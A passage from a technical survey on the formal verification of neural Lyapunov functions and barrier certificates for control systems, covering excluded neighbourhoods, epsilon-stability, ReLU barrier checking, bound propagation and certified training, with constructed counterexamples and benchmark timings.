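This example contradicts a remark by Huang and colleagues, who conclude from such a check that every trajectory starting in the region "will ultimately enter and remain within the ball". An ordinary system is a switched system with one mode, and the one here satisfies their conditions outside the ball but leaves the ball twice in every cycle. They can instead conclude that trajectories starting in a suitable sublevel set remain in {V ≤ M}. That set equals the ball only if V is constant on the ball's surface.

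If the checked region had a radius of 0.8 instead, the check would still pass, but no sublevel set with a level above M would fit inside the region. The pass would then prove nothing about where trajectories end up, and trajectories starting very close to the origin would leave the region.

Excluding a sublevel set instead of a ball avoids the mismatch. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) checks only states where V is at least some floor ε. Its theorem guarantees that trajectories converge exponentially to a ball of radius √(ε/λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in V's quadratic term. With the elongated V above and ε = 1, the radius is 1, the same as the bound by M.

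### Jumps in discrete time

The bound by M relies on trajectories leaving the ball through its surface, which a discrete-time system can jump over.

In a constructed example, let the next state be F(x) = x/2 for |x| ≥ 0.1 and

F(x) = x/2 + 100x(1 − 10|x|)

for |x| < 0.1. The function F is continuous, and F(0) = 0. With V = x², every step that starts in 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 cuts V to a quarter, so the check passes on that region. But a system at 0.05 jumps to 2.525 in one step, far outside the region.

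A discrete-time proof therefore needs a further condition on the steps that start inside the ball. Let M⁺ be the largest value that V takes on the ball and on all the states that F reaches from it in one step. If {V ≤ M⁺} fits inside the region, and no step from a sublevel set leaves the region, the earlier argument works with M⁺ in place of M. A bound on F can be used to estimate M⁺. If ‖F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖, a step from the ball ends at most Lρ from the origin. In the example, L is about 100, so the bound allows steps that end about 10 from the origin, and the condition correctly fails.

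*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers* states that a check with an excluded neighbourhood can support practical stability if suitable Lipschitz, invariance and equilibrium conditions also hold. A Lipschitz condition bounds steepness, as L does. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* proves a result of this form. After finitely many steps, the state stays in a sublevel set whose level is a constant times ε, provided that this set fits inside the certified one, and it returns to the ball infinitely often. The theorem does not guarantee that the state stays in the ball.

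### How training leaves violations in the ball

Counterexample-guided training can produce the first example by itself. Take the constructed system ẋ = x − x³ + u with the controller u = −kx, keep V = x² fixed and train only k. The closed loop is ẋ = x(1 − k − x²), and

V̇ = 2x²(1 − k − x²).

The origin is stable only if k is at least 1. Training starts at k = 0, where V rises at every non-zero state with |x| < 1. Each counterexample raises k, which confines the violations to |x| < √(1 − k). Once k exceeds 0.99, they all fit inside the excluded ball, so the solver finds no more counterexamples and training ends. At k = 0.9975, the closed loop is the same as in the first example.

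Training is unlikely to overshoot k = 1 by chance. At x = 0.1, the violation falls by only 0.02 for each unit of k. If that state were the only sample, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise k by 0.0002, and the loss is zero once k reaches 0.99. Adding an offset to the loss can help if the offset is large enough. Requiring V̇ ≤ −0.01 at x = 0.1 pushes k to 1.49, well into the stable range, but an offset of 0.0001 pushes it only to 0.995, which is still below 1.

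Only random samples could correct a violation inside the ball, and few of them land there. Chang and colleagues used 500 samples for the pendulum. If these were spread evenly over the disc of radius 6, an average of about 3.5 would fall within 0.5 of the origin, and about 0.6 within 0.2. The violations are also too small to affect training much. In the first example, V̇ never exceeds about 0.000003, so even a sample at the state with the largest violation would add almost nothing to the loss.

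Starting the controller from LQR gives some protection. For this system, with equal weights on squared state and squared input, LQR gives k ≈ 2.41, so the origin is stable from the start. The Lyapunov risk then does not favor lowering k during training. In general, though, training changes the controller and V together, and a good initial controller proves nothing about the trained one. LQR also did not help the path-following vehicle, whose target was not an equilibrium.

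A misplaced minimum ends up in the ball in the same way. With V = (x − a)² and ẋ = −x, the violations lie between 0 and a, and training on counterexamples moves a toward 0 until that interval fits inside the ball. This leftover violation is harmless because the system is stable and only the certificate is slightly wrong, whereas the unstable origin is a fault in the controller. A check that skips the ball gives the same result for both.

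### Epsilon-stability

Ordinary stability requires that for every distance τ, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the origin stays within τ of it. Epsilon-stability requires this only when τ is at least ε. Here ε is a distance, not the squared radius in the solver's formula. Within ε of the origin, the system may oscillate or drift. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, credit the definition to Gao and colleagues, who wanted stability proofs that numerical errors cannot break.

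Of the two constructed continuous-time systems, the first is ε-stable for any ε of 0.05 or more, and the second only for ε of about 0.96 or more.

Epsilon-stability concerns only systems that start near the origin, so a trajectory that starts close to the edge of the ε-ball may leave it. Tan and Platzer contrast epsilon-stability with the stability of a set, which requires a system that starts near the set to stay near it. For a closed set, this implies that trajectories starting in the set never leave it.

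When a check excludes a ball around the origin, the ε it supports is generally larger than the ball's radius. In continuous time, a system that starts inside the ball stays in {V ≤ M}, where M is the maximum of V on the ball, so the supported ε is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of that set. Proving ε-stability for a chosen ε requires a smaller excluded ball, on which V stays below its minimum at distance ε or more from the origin. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and ε = 0.1, that minimum is 0.01. The maximum of V on a ball of radius r is 100r², so r must be below 0.01.

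The original method for proving epsilon-stability requires this gap between the two values, but the formula in *Neural Lyapunov Control* does not test for it. *A General Framework* mentions epsilon-stability when it defends exclusion, but the usual Lyapunov inequalities do not test for the gap either. Once training has finished, V is a known function, and bounding the two values is much easier than finding the certificate.

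Small values of ε are achievable. Tan and Platzer proved epsilon-stability for a simplified jet-engine model with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete steps. The balls in *Neural Lyapunov Control* are a billion times wider. For a position in metres, 10⁻¹⁰ would be about the width of an atom, and a disturbance that small is insignificant.

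Epsilon-stability is enough when the system doesn't need to come closer than ε to the target, for example because the sensors cannot measure smaller errors or the specification only requires a robot to park within a centimetre. It is not enough if the system is claimed to converge to the target, or if constant small movements would wear out a gearbox. In each case, the relevant distance is the one obtained from {V ≤ M}, in physical units, not the radius of the ball.

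Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that trajectories may leave the excluded ball. To establish convergence to the origin, they assume that the ball lies inside a sublevel set {V ≤ c₂} on which a second, quadratic Lyapunov function proves convergence. The trained function then proves that the system reaches level c₂, and the quadratic one proves that it converges from there to the origin. The smallest possible c₂ is M, so the second proof has to cover all of {V ≤ M}. In the elongated example, that set includes states out to |x₁| = 1.

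The assumption is called mild because a system worth controlling should have a linear approximation that some controller can stabilise. But this only shows that a stabilising controller exists, and the assumption can still fail for a particular controller. For example, many controllers stabilise ẋ = x − x³ + u, but u = −kx with k = 0.9975 leaves the origin unstable.

The paper also defines the ball inconsistently. The solver's formula excludes states with ‖x‖² < ε, while the assumption defines the ball as ‖x‖ ≤ ε. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, ε is 0.2 and the region has a radius of 1.2. The printed formula excludes everything within about 0.45 of the origin, but the theorem requires the trained function to satisfy the conditions everywhere in the region beyond 0.2. If the experiments used the printed formula, the ring between 0.2 and about 0.45 went unchecked.

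*SCORE* (2026) also assumes a local proof, but for an inner sublevel set that directly borders the region it checks. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) instead proves the inner part with a separate bound and uses the solver only for the outer shell.

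## Barrier certificates and conditions that apply to only some states

The condition on Ḃ for a barrier certificate applies only where B = 0, so the network's values determine which states it covers. The excluded ball around an equilibrium is different, because an engineer fixes it before training starts. Training can make a barrier candidate pass by moving its zero level away from states that would violate the condition. This is often legitimate, because a barrier only has to protect the set it encloses, but training can also shrink that set until it contains little or nothing.

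### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a barrier certificate that leaves the choice of controller open. The dynamics are ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with limits on the input u. At every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input must satisfy

Ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(B(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant times B. B may fall inside the set {B ≥ 0}, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. The inequality is meant to make the set control invariant: from every state in it, some choice of inputs keeps the system there forever. A safety filter can then pass on an ordinary controller's commands and change them only when the inequality would fail.

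*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole check as one formula. Every safe state must have either B < 0 or an input that satisfies the inequality, and every unsafe state must have B < 0. If B = −1 everywhere, every state meets its requirement and the formula is true, but the certified set is empty. An empty set is trivially control invariant because it contains no state from which the system could leave.

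Less extreme candidates can pass in the same way. In the constructed system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, a controller can hold the state only within |x| ≤ 1. Further out, the state runs away even at full input. Let the safe states be |x| ≤ 2, and let B = c − x² and α(B) = B. The best input gives Ḃ = −2x² + 2|x|, so the inequality becomes

2|x| − 3x² + c ≥ 0 for all |x| ≤ √c.

The left side is concave in |x|, so it is enough to check the two ends, where it equals c and 2√c − 2c. Both are nonnegative for every c from 0 to 1, so the formula is true for all of these values. At c = 1 the set contains every state that a controller could keep safe, but at c = 0.0001 it contains only |x| ≤ 0.01. The formula is also true for negative c, because the set is then empty.

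Vertovec and colleagues report that their formula holds on 100% of the state space for all six of their networks. It would also hold everywhere for the constant B = −1. Their training loss is stricter than this check and discourages that solution. It penalises values of B below a positive margin at samples from the safe set, and it applies the inequality to all of those samples, including any with B < 0, where the constant −1 violates it.

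### Ruling out an empty set

The most direct safeguard is to require B to be non-negative on an initial set, which rules out B = −1. In the example, an initial set of |x| ≤ 0.1 rules out any c below 0.01 but still allows values from 0.01 up to 1. If the machine might start at 0.5, the initial set has to include that state.

The check on the initial set can also pass without testing the sign of the barrier B there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in two steps. The first proves that the zero level of B does not cross the initial set, which is assumed to be connected, so B has the same sign throughout the set. The second is meant to find that sign by evaluating B at one random state in the set. As printed, however, it evaluates the function that defines the initial set, which is positive at every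 state in the set by definition. This is presumably a misprint for B, but a program that followed the text could accept a barrier that is negative at every initial state.

Another safeguard is a positive margin. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) requires B ≥ 0.001 on the initial set and B ≤ −0.001 on the unsafe set for a benchmark from Fossil, so that the certified set has an interior. Without an interior, the safety claim can be false. For example, suppose a state starts at 0 and moves right at constant speed, ẋ = 1, with B = −x² and the unsafe set x ≥ 1. The inequality applies only at 0, where it holds because B and Ḃ are both zero. All the conditions are met, yet the system becomes unsafe after one second. This cannot happen if B is positive at the start and α(B) = B, because Ḃ ≥ −B implies B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−t), which never reaches zero.

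A margin is measured in units of B, though, not in distance. If the slope of B is at most L, a margin of μ guarantees only that the initial set is at least μ/L from the edge of the certified set. Multiplying a network's output by 1,000 turns a margin of 0.000001 into 0.001 without moving that edge. A margin also does not make training enlarge the set further once the margin is met. In the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues, an ordinary penalty loss reached zero within about 2,000 steps, and the weights then stopped changing.

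Vertovec and colleagues mention maximising the volume of the certified set as an alternative to an initial set. In the scalar example, this would push c up to 1. But a large set can still leave out the state in which an operator switches the machine on. If the reward for volume is only a term in the training loss, passing verification doesn't guarantee any particular volume, so someone has to measure it afterwards.

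*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a certificate for reaching a goal as a function V that satisfies V̇ ≤ −β(V), where β is a function like α, and whose set {V ≤ 0} is non-empty and lies inside the goal. If ẋ = 1, β(V) = V and V = e^(−x), the decrease condition holds everywhere, but V never reaches zero and the state goes to infinity. Only the requirement that the set be non-empty rules out this V.

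Their training loss for the barrier B is weaker than their definition because it averages over samples before replacing a negative result with zero, so samples that satisfy a condition can offset samples that violate it. For example, their convention requires B to be at most zero at starting states, but values of −3 and 1 there average to −1, which gives no loss. As printed, the term for unsafe states also has the wrong sign, so B = −1 everywhere has zero loss even though it labels every state safe. The exact loss, printed just before this one, has the right sign.

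### The thin zero level

When the controller is fixed, the condition on Ḃ is hard to sample, because random states almost never land exactly on the zero level. The band that Peruffo and colleagues train on instead, |B| ≤ β, involves a trade-off. Consider the constructed system ẋ = x(0.81 − x²) with B = 1 − x². Then

Ḃ = 2x²(x² − 0.81),

which is 0.38 at |x| = 1, so the barrier is valid. If the samples are spread evenly over |x| ≤ 2, a band of |B| ≤ 0.01 contains 0.5% of them, or two or three out of 500. A band of |B| ≤ 0.3 contains 15%, but some of these have x² between 0.7 and 0.81, where B falls. A loss that penalises falling values in the band would penalise this valid barrier, and a verifier that used the band would reject it. Peruffo and colleagues' verifier tests the exact zero level, so their band affects only training.

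The inequality for control barrier functions applies to the whole set {B ≥ 0}, so samples easily land where it applies. It lets B decrease inside the set, at a rate limited by α. The barrier above satisfies the inequality with α(B) = B but violates it with α(B) = 0.1B, for example at x² = 0.5, even though the barrier is still valid. The inequality is therefore stricter than necessary for any fixed α. Vertovec and colleagues set the constant in α to 1 in all their experiments.

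A non-strict condition at the zero level can also let an invalid certificate pass. In the sign convention used here, Peruffo and colleagues require only Ḃ ≥ 0 where B = 0. Take ẋ = 1 again, with starting states from −1 to −0.5, unsafe states x ≥ 1 and B = −x³. B is at least 0.125 on the starting states and at most −1 on the unsafe ones. Its only zero is at x = 0, where Ḃ = −3x² = 0, so every condition holds. Yet the system moves through 0 into the unsafe set. A margin on the initial set does not help, because the flaw is that B is flat where the trajectory crosses zero. Requiring Ḃ > 0 there, as in LLM2Cert, rules this out. Peruffo and colleagues' reward for samples in the band makes such a flat spot less likely, but their verifier does not test for it.

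### Exact verification of ReLU barriers

A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), so a network B built from such neurons is linear on each of many polyhedral regions, with kinks where the regions meet. B has no derivative at the kinks. Checking the condition only where the derivative exists is not enough, even though the kinks have zero volume. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the system escapes through a kink.

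The barrier B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| has a diamond-shaped safe set. The dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, with no limit on u. On each side of the diamond, a large enough input with the correct sign satisfies the condition. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the right side requires u ≤ −5 and the left side requires u ≥ 5, so no input satisfies both. Since x₂ grows at a rate of 5 there whatever u is, the state leaves the safe set through the corner.

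Zhang and colleagues therefore also check the kinks, where the linear regions of B meet. Their program uses interval bounds to find the small boxes that the zero level of B may cross, lists the linear regions in those boxes, and solves an optimisation problem for each region and each group of regions that meet. At a kink, at least one of the regions must have an allowed input that moves the state into that region without lowering B. If n regions meet at a point, there can be 2ⁿ − 1 groups to check.

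Ren and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this method. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser may stop at a local minimum and miss a violation, so a pass is reliable only if the optimiser found the true minimum. The method can also reject valid barriers because optimisers cannot handle strict inequalities, so a test meant for the inside of a region also covers its border.

A test can reject a valid barrier, as this constructed example shows. Near a corner at the origin, let B be x₂ − x₁ on the right, 10(x₂ + x₁) on the left, and −9x₁ + (11/3)x₂ in the wedge x₂ ≥ 3|x₁| between them. The pieces join continuously, and the safe set near the corner is x₂ ≥ |x₁|. Let the velocity be (1, 1.5) everywhere. B rises at rate 0.5 along the right edge of the safe set and 25 along the left edge, so no trajectory leaves the set. In the wedge, B falls at rate 3.5, which is harmless because the wedge touches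 the edge of the safe set only at the corner. But at the corner, B = 0 and the wedge's formula gives Ḃ = −3.5, so a test that includes the wedge's border rejects the barrier.

Ren and colleagues' condition applies to a region only if the zero level runs through it or along one of its faces. Touching it at a corner is not enough. For a system with a fixed controller, trajectories cannot leave the set {B ≥ 0} if and only if Ḃ ≥ 0 wherever the zero level meets one of these regions, with Ḃ computed using that region's own slope. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a single violation proves that the barrier is invalid.

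The program starts from one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find a region that crosses the zero level, where B = 0. It then follows the zero level from region to region through shared faces. An optimiser searches each region for violations. If it finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, dReal must prove that none exist.

The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues give no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds. "8 + 8" means two layers of eight neurons.

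| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | 2025 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | valid, 3.9 | valid, 24 |
| Arch3 | 2 | 128 | invalid, 205 | unknown, 198 |
| Complex | 3 | 32 | valid, 5.3 | unknown, 135 |
| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | valid, 19,686 | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 16 | valid, 9.6 | unknown, 286 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | invalid, 22,571 | out of memory |
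| Decay | 6 | 8 + 8 | valid, 348 | unknown, 4,381 |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | invalid, 31,113 | out of memory |

In the full comparison of 24 barriers, the newer method proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. Of the 17 valid ones, the older method accepted five, ran out of memory on three, and finished without an answer on nine. Exact checking is still slow, and the check in the last row, for a network with 24 hidden neurons, would take more than eight hours.

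The newer method also relies on two assumptions that the program does not test. The first is that the set {B ≥ 0} has an interior and that B is zero exactly on its boundary. The constant B = −1 violates this, but it cannot pass anyway because the program cannot start without a state where B is positive. The second is that the boundary is connected. If it is not, an invalid candidate can pass.

In a constructed example, let the set {B ≥ 0} be a ring with inner and outer radii of about 1 and 2, and let ẋ = x, so that everything moves outwards. The initial set is a small disc around (−1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is everything more than 2.5 from the origin. Repeatedly halving the line from (−1.5, 0) to the unsafe state (3, 0) leads to the inner edge of the ring, at (−1, 0). The flow points into the ring along the whole inner edge, so the flow condition passes. The inner edge crosses neither the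 initial set nor the unsafe set, so the other two conditions also pass. The program never visits the outer edge because it is not connected to the inner one, but every trajectory from the initial set leaves through the outer edge and becomes unsafe.

### Linear bounds over whole cells

Vertovec and colleagues give up exactness in return for speed and smooth activations such as tanh. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and compute linear upper and lower bounds on B, its gradient and the dynamics over each one. Ḃ multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, so they also need bounds on products. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, which gives

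ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

With a₀ and b₀ fixed, the right side contains no product of two unknowns. If the bounds prove a violation on any simplex, the barrier is invalid. If they are inconclusive, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge.

On two systems with networks of 64 + 64 neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two other systems, including one with a network of 128 + 256 + 128 neurons, on which this took 145 seconds. The slowest run, also on a network of 64 + 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and required about three million simplices.

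Some valid barriers stay undecided no matter how often the program splits. In the example with B = c − x², when c = 1 the inequality holds with no slack at |x| = 1, so bounds that are even slightly loose near there can never prove it. At c = 0.99 the slack is about 0.01, so enough splitting can prove the inequality. This kind of method therefore tends to certify sets slightly smaller than the largest possible one.

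The formula also does not account for behaviour outside the modelled state space. In the benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, the safe set limits the cart's position to within 2 of the centre, while the state space also limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees. A pole at 30 degrees that is still falling leaves the state space immediately, whatever force the motor applies. The formula does not require B < 0 at such a state, so if the network's output is non-negative there, the formula can be true even though the certified set is not control invariant.

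### Monotone networks

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoid both solvers and bounds by considering only monotone systems. A discrete-time system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic can behave this way, since more cars on a road now never mean fewer later. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, so any state at least as large as an unsafe one in every variable is unsafe too. Alavi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. They build monotone networks from non-negative weights and from maxima and minima.

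In their convention, B is low at safe states, and a system that starts a step with B ≤ δ must end it with B ≤ δ. For a rectangular cell with lower corner a and upper corner b, if B(a) > δ, then B exceeds δ on the whole cell and the condition does not apply there. Otherwise it is enough that B(F(b)) ≤ δ, because every other state in the cell moves to a state no larger than F(b). Checking the two corners is therefore enough for the whole cell, and the program needs only a simulator, not equations. A training loss of zero at the corners is a proof, so no separate verifier is needed.

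The loss uses the same exemption, so training can remove a cell's term by raising B above δ at the cell's lower corner. This cannot happen everywhere, because another term keeps B low on the initial set.

On a population model, a counterexample-guided method failed to converge within 12 hours with three or more state variables, while the monotone method handled 100 variables in 10 seconds. On a network of 13,659 oscillators based on a power grid, the monotone method took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables only if the number of cells stays fixed.

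These systems are far larger than the six-variable ones in the ReLU comparison, but many control problems do not satisfy the restrictions. An unsafe set such as "any road section with a density above 40" is upper-closed, but a pillar in the middle of a room is not, because a robot can be safe on its far side. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their benchmarks are already monotone.

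The method also assumes monotonicity from prior knowledge without testing it. Suppose B(x) = x, δ = 5, and a simulator moves 4 to 3 and 5 to 4. The cell from 4 to 5 then passes, even if the real system moves 4.5 to 9.

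## 2023–2026: Cheap attacks, bound propagation and certified training

The training loops of 2018 to 2020 ran a solver in every round, which limited the size of the systems they could handle. In 2023, *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* combined gradient search with a solver. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the solver from the training loop. They search for counterexamples with gradient ascent, which takes little compute and runs in large batches on a graphics processor, and leave the formal proof until training has finished. Gradient search cannot prove that a certificate is valid, so the method depends on that final proof.

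### Projected gradient search

Yang and colleagues work in discrete time, where the state jumps from x to F(x), and choose a box that contains the target. Every state in the box with V(x) < ρ must satisfy two conditions:

- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), so V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ,
- F(x) lies in the box.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ are exempt from the requirement that V fall. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, although they certified only a sublevel set inside it. That requirement was too strict for a six-variable model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, and the search always found violations during training. With the exemption, the search eventually found none.

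One round of training has three steps.

1. The program samples states on the surface of the box, moves them down the slope of V, and sets ρ to a multiple of the lowest value it finds.
2. It samples states in the box and moves each one up the slope of the violation. After every step it puts any state that has left the box back on the nearest edge. This is the "projection" in projected gradient search.
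3. It adds the final states to the training data and adjusts the networks by gradient descent on all the states collected so far.

The scalar system from before, ẋ = −x + x³ − kx with V = x² and |x| ≤ 2, shows what the second step gains. At k = 2.9,

V̇ = 2x²(x² − 3.9),

which is positive only for |x| above 1.975, or 1.3% of the region. The slope of V̇ is 4x(2x² − 3.9). From x = 1.5, a step of 0.05 times the slope leads to 1.68. The next step leads to 2.27, and the projection returns the state to 2, where V̇ = 0.8. Every start beyond |x| = 1.40 ends there, so 30% of random starts find the violation, against 1.3% of random samples without the search. The other 70% slide towards the origin, where V̇ has a local maximum of zero.

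The result depends on which function the search maximizes. Yang and colleagues print a function clipped at zero, which is flat wherever the conditions hold, so a search that starts there never moves. In the scalar example, clipping would bring the success rate back down to 1.3%. Li and colleagues maximize an unclipped function in their two-stage method.

The final check took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 8.9 hours for a drone that has to estimate its height and tilt from lidar readings. The drone problem has eight variables because the estimation errors count as part of the state. Training the drone's controller took about seven and a half minutes, so nearly all of the computing time now went to the proof.

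### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The verifier that Yang and colleagues used, alpha-beta-CROWN, encloses a complicated function between two linear ones. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron, max(0, z), lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. In their tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues explain how the program combines these lines. It starts at the network's output, a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For a lower bound on the output, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the layer before, and the program repeats the replacement until it reaches the state variables. A linear function on a box has its minimum at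 a corner, so the last step is trivial. The whole pass costs about as much as computing a gradient.

Linear bounds are usually much tighter than intervals because they keep track of how each term varies with the state. In the first scalar example, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.82 for 2x² − 2x⁴ on 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, and the proof needed five pieces. Linear bounds need one. The tangent to x² at 0.7 lies below the curve, so 2x² ≥ 2.8x − 0.98. The straight line between the ends of x⁴ lies above it, so 2x⁴ ≤ 2.968x − 1.359. Subtracting gives

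2x² − 2x⁴ ≥ 0.379 − 0.168x,

which is at least 0.22 on the interval.

On a wider interval, 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, the same method gives a lower bound of about −0.34, which is inconclusive. Branch-and-bound then splits the interval in half and bounds each half separately. The half from 0.525 to 0.95 passes, but the other fails. Two more splits, each of the piece closest to the origin, leave four pieces that all pass. The two narrowest are closest to the origin, where the function is small. Yang and colleagues adjusted the verifier to split at the target state for the same reason.

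With several state variables, the program must also choose which one to split along. One rule cuts the longest edge. Another multiplies each edge's length by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and cuts the edge with the largest product. The program handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. In practice it runs a gradient search first, since one real counterexample is enough to reject the candidate, then computes bounds in a single pass, and only then starts branch-and-bound.

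Continuous-time systems are harder to verify because V̇ multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues derived tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, then compared alpha-beta-CROWN using these bounds with dReal. dReal took almost 11 hours on the Van der Pol oscillator and 114 seconds on the path-following vehicle, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 3.9 and 3.8 seconds. For a pole balanced on a cart, which has four variables, dReal returned no answer and alpha-beta-CROWN took 21 hours. For the six-variable drone, alpha-beta-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that trajectories cannot leave one sublevel set.

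### Certified training

Training on counterexamples can produce a network that satisfies the condition but has loose bounds, and the verifier then has to split the region into a huge number of boxes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds themselves. This works because the bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can lower the worst violation that the verifier cannot rule out in a box. Their loss averages the following over boxes that together cover the region:

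max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ max(0, g + ε)

Here ḡ is the proved upper bound on the violation anywhere in the box, g is the largest violation a gradient search finds there, and ε is a small margin. The weight λ is only 0.0001.

The scalar example shows how this differs from training on counterexamples. On the box 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 2, V̇ = 2x²(x² − 1 − k), where 2x² lies between 0.02 and 8 and x² − 1 − k is at most 3 − k. For k below 3, the upper bound on V̇ is therefore 8(3 − k), and gradient descent raises k without first having to find the counterexample x = 2. For k above 3, the bound becomes 0.02(3 − k), which is negative and so proves the condition on the entire box.

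But the bound also depends on how the function is written. Expanded, V̇ is 2x⁴ − 2(1 + k)x². The first term is at most 32 and the second subtracts at least 0.02(1 + k), so the bound is negative only if k exceeds 1,599. Training on this bound would produce a controller far more aggressive than necessary, since k = 3.01 is enough. Smaller boxes solve the problem because the bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink.

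Shi and colleagues therefore split boxes during training. After each pass through the data, they halve every box whose bound is still positive, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss. For the drone with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. By the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 94% of them, leaving more than a million unproven. All the boxes then went to alpha-beta-CROWN, which continued splitting them and finished the proof after visiting 2.7 billion boxes.

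This verification took 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the controller of Yang and colleagues. The certified region was 164 times larger but still fills only about 0.1% of the eight-dimensional box. When the verifier started from the undivided region, it reached a 12-hour limit without an answer. Training took 2 hours instead of seven and a half minutes, but the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the six-variable drone, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours.

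This condition has the same loophole as the condition for control barrier functions. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, almost every state is exempt and the bounds are easy to satisfy. Shi and colleagues add a term that pushes V down until a chosen share of random states lies in the certified region. Yang and colleagues instead pick states that the region should contain.

### A loss that proves the barrier

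Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, drop the separate check. In their sign convention B is positive on the unsafe set, at most zero on the initial set, and falling wherever it equals zero. Each round of training computes three losses from bounds on whole sets:

- the amount by which the lower bound of B on the unsafe set falls short of a small ε,
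- the amount by which the upper bound of B on the initial set exceeds zero,
- the amount by which the upper bound of Ḃ exceeds −ε, added up over pieces that cover the zero level.

The program finds those pieces by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding every part where the bounds exclude B = 0. It repeats this after each update because the zero level moves when the weights change. The remaining pieces always cover the whole zero level, so training cannot satisfy the condition merely by leaving no samples near that level, as happened to Peruffo and colleagues. No loss can be negative, so the sum is zero only if all three conditions hold. An average over samples, like the one Jin and colleagues used, can be zero even if they do not all hold. In Alavi and colleagues' method, a zero loss is also a proof, but the system must be monotone.

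On a linear benchmark with eight state variables, the set-based method took 1.0 seconds on average and succeeded in all ten runs, while FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks that Kranzlmüller and colleagues report, although they describe it as "consistently slower". On one of those four, which has an exponential in its dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the set-based method took 19.

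The set-based method succeeded in every run on all 13 benchmarks, but with networks selected to suit each one. In a separate experiment on three benchmarks, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the network and on how finely the program divided the zero level. A purely linear network never solved the exponential benchmark within 10,000 passes. Such failures waste time but don't produce a false certificate, because the loss never reaches zero. Like a pass from any sound verifier, a zero loss proves the three conditions only for the equations and state space that the user supplied.

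### When a search finds nothing

The systems that verifiers cannot handle are often the ones people most want to control, so it matters how strongly an unsuccessful gradient search suggests that a certificate is valid. If the search would reach a violation from a share p of starting states, then n independent random starts all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the scalar example p is 0.30, so ten starts all miss about 3% of the time.

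Nobody knows p in advance, and it can be tiny in high dimensions. If the states that lead to a violation form a box a tenth as wide as the region in each of 12 directions, p is 10⁻¹², and a million random starts have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a violation. An unsuccessful search with n random starts gives a statistical upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. But p depends on the search as well as the candidate. In the scalar example, using the clipped function lowers p from 0.30 to 0.013, although V and the controller are the same.

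### Three levels of checking

Li and colleagues use three checks of decreasing strength, depending on what a system's size allows.

- Formal proof: alpha-beta-CROWN proves that V falls throughout the region between two level sets and that trajectories cannot leave through the edge of the box.
- Gradient attack: a strong search looks for violations of the same conditions and finds none.
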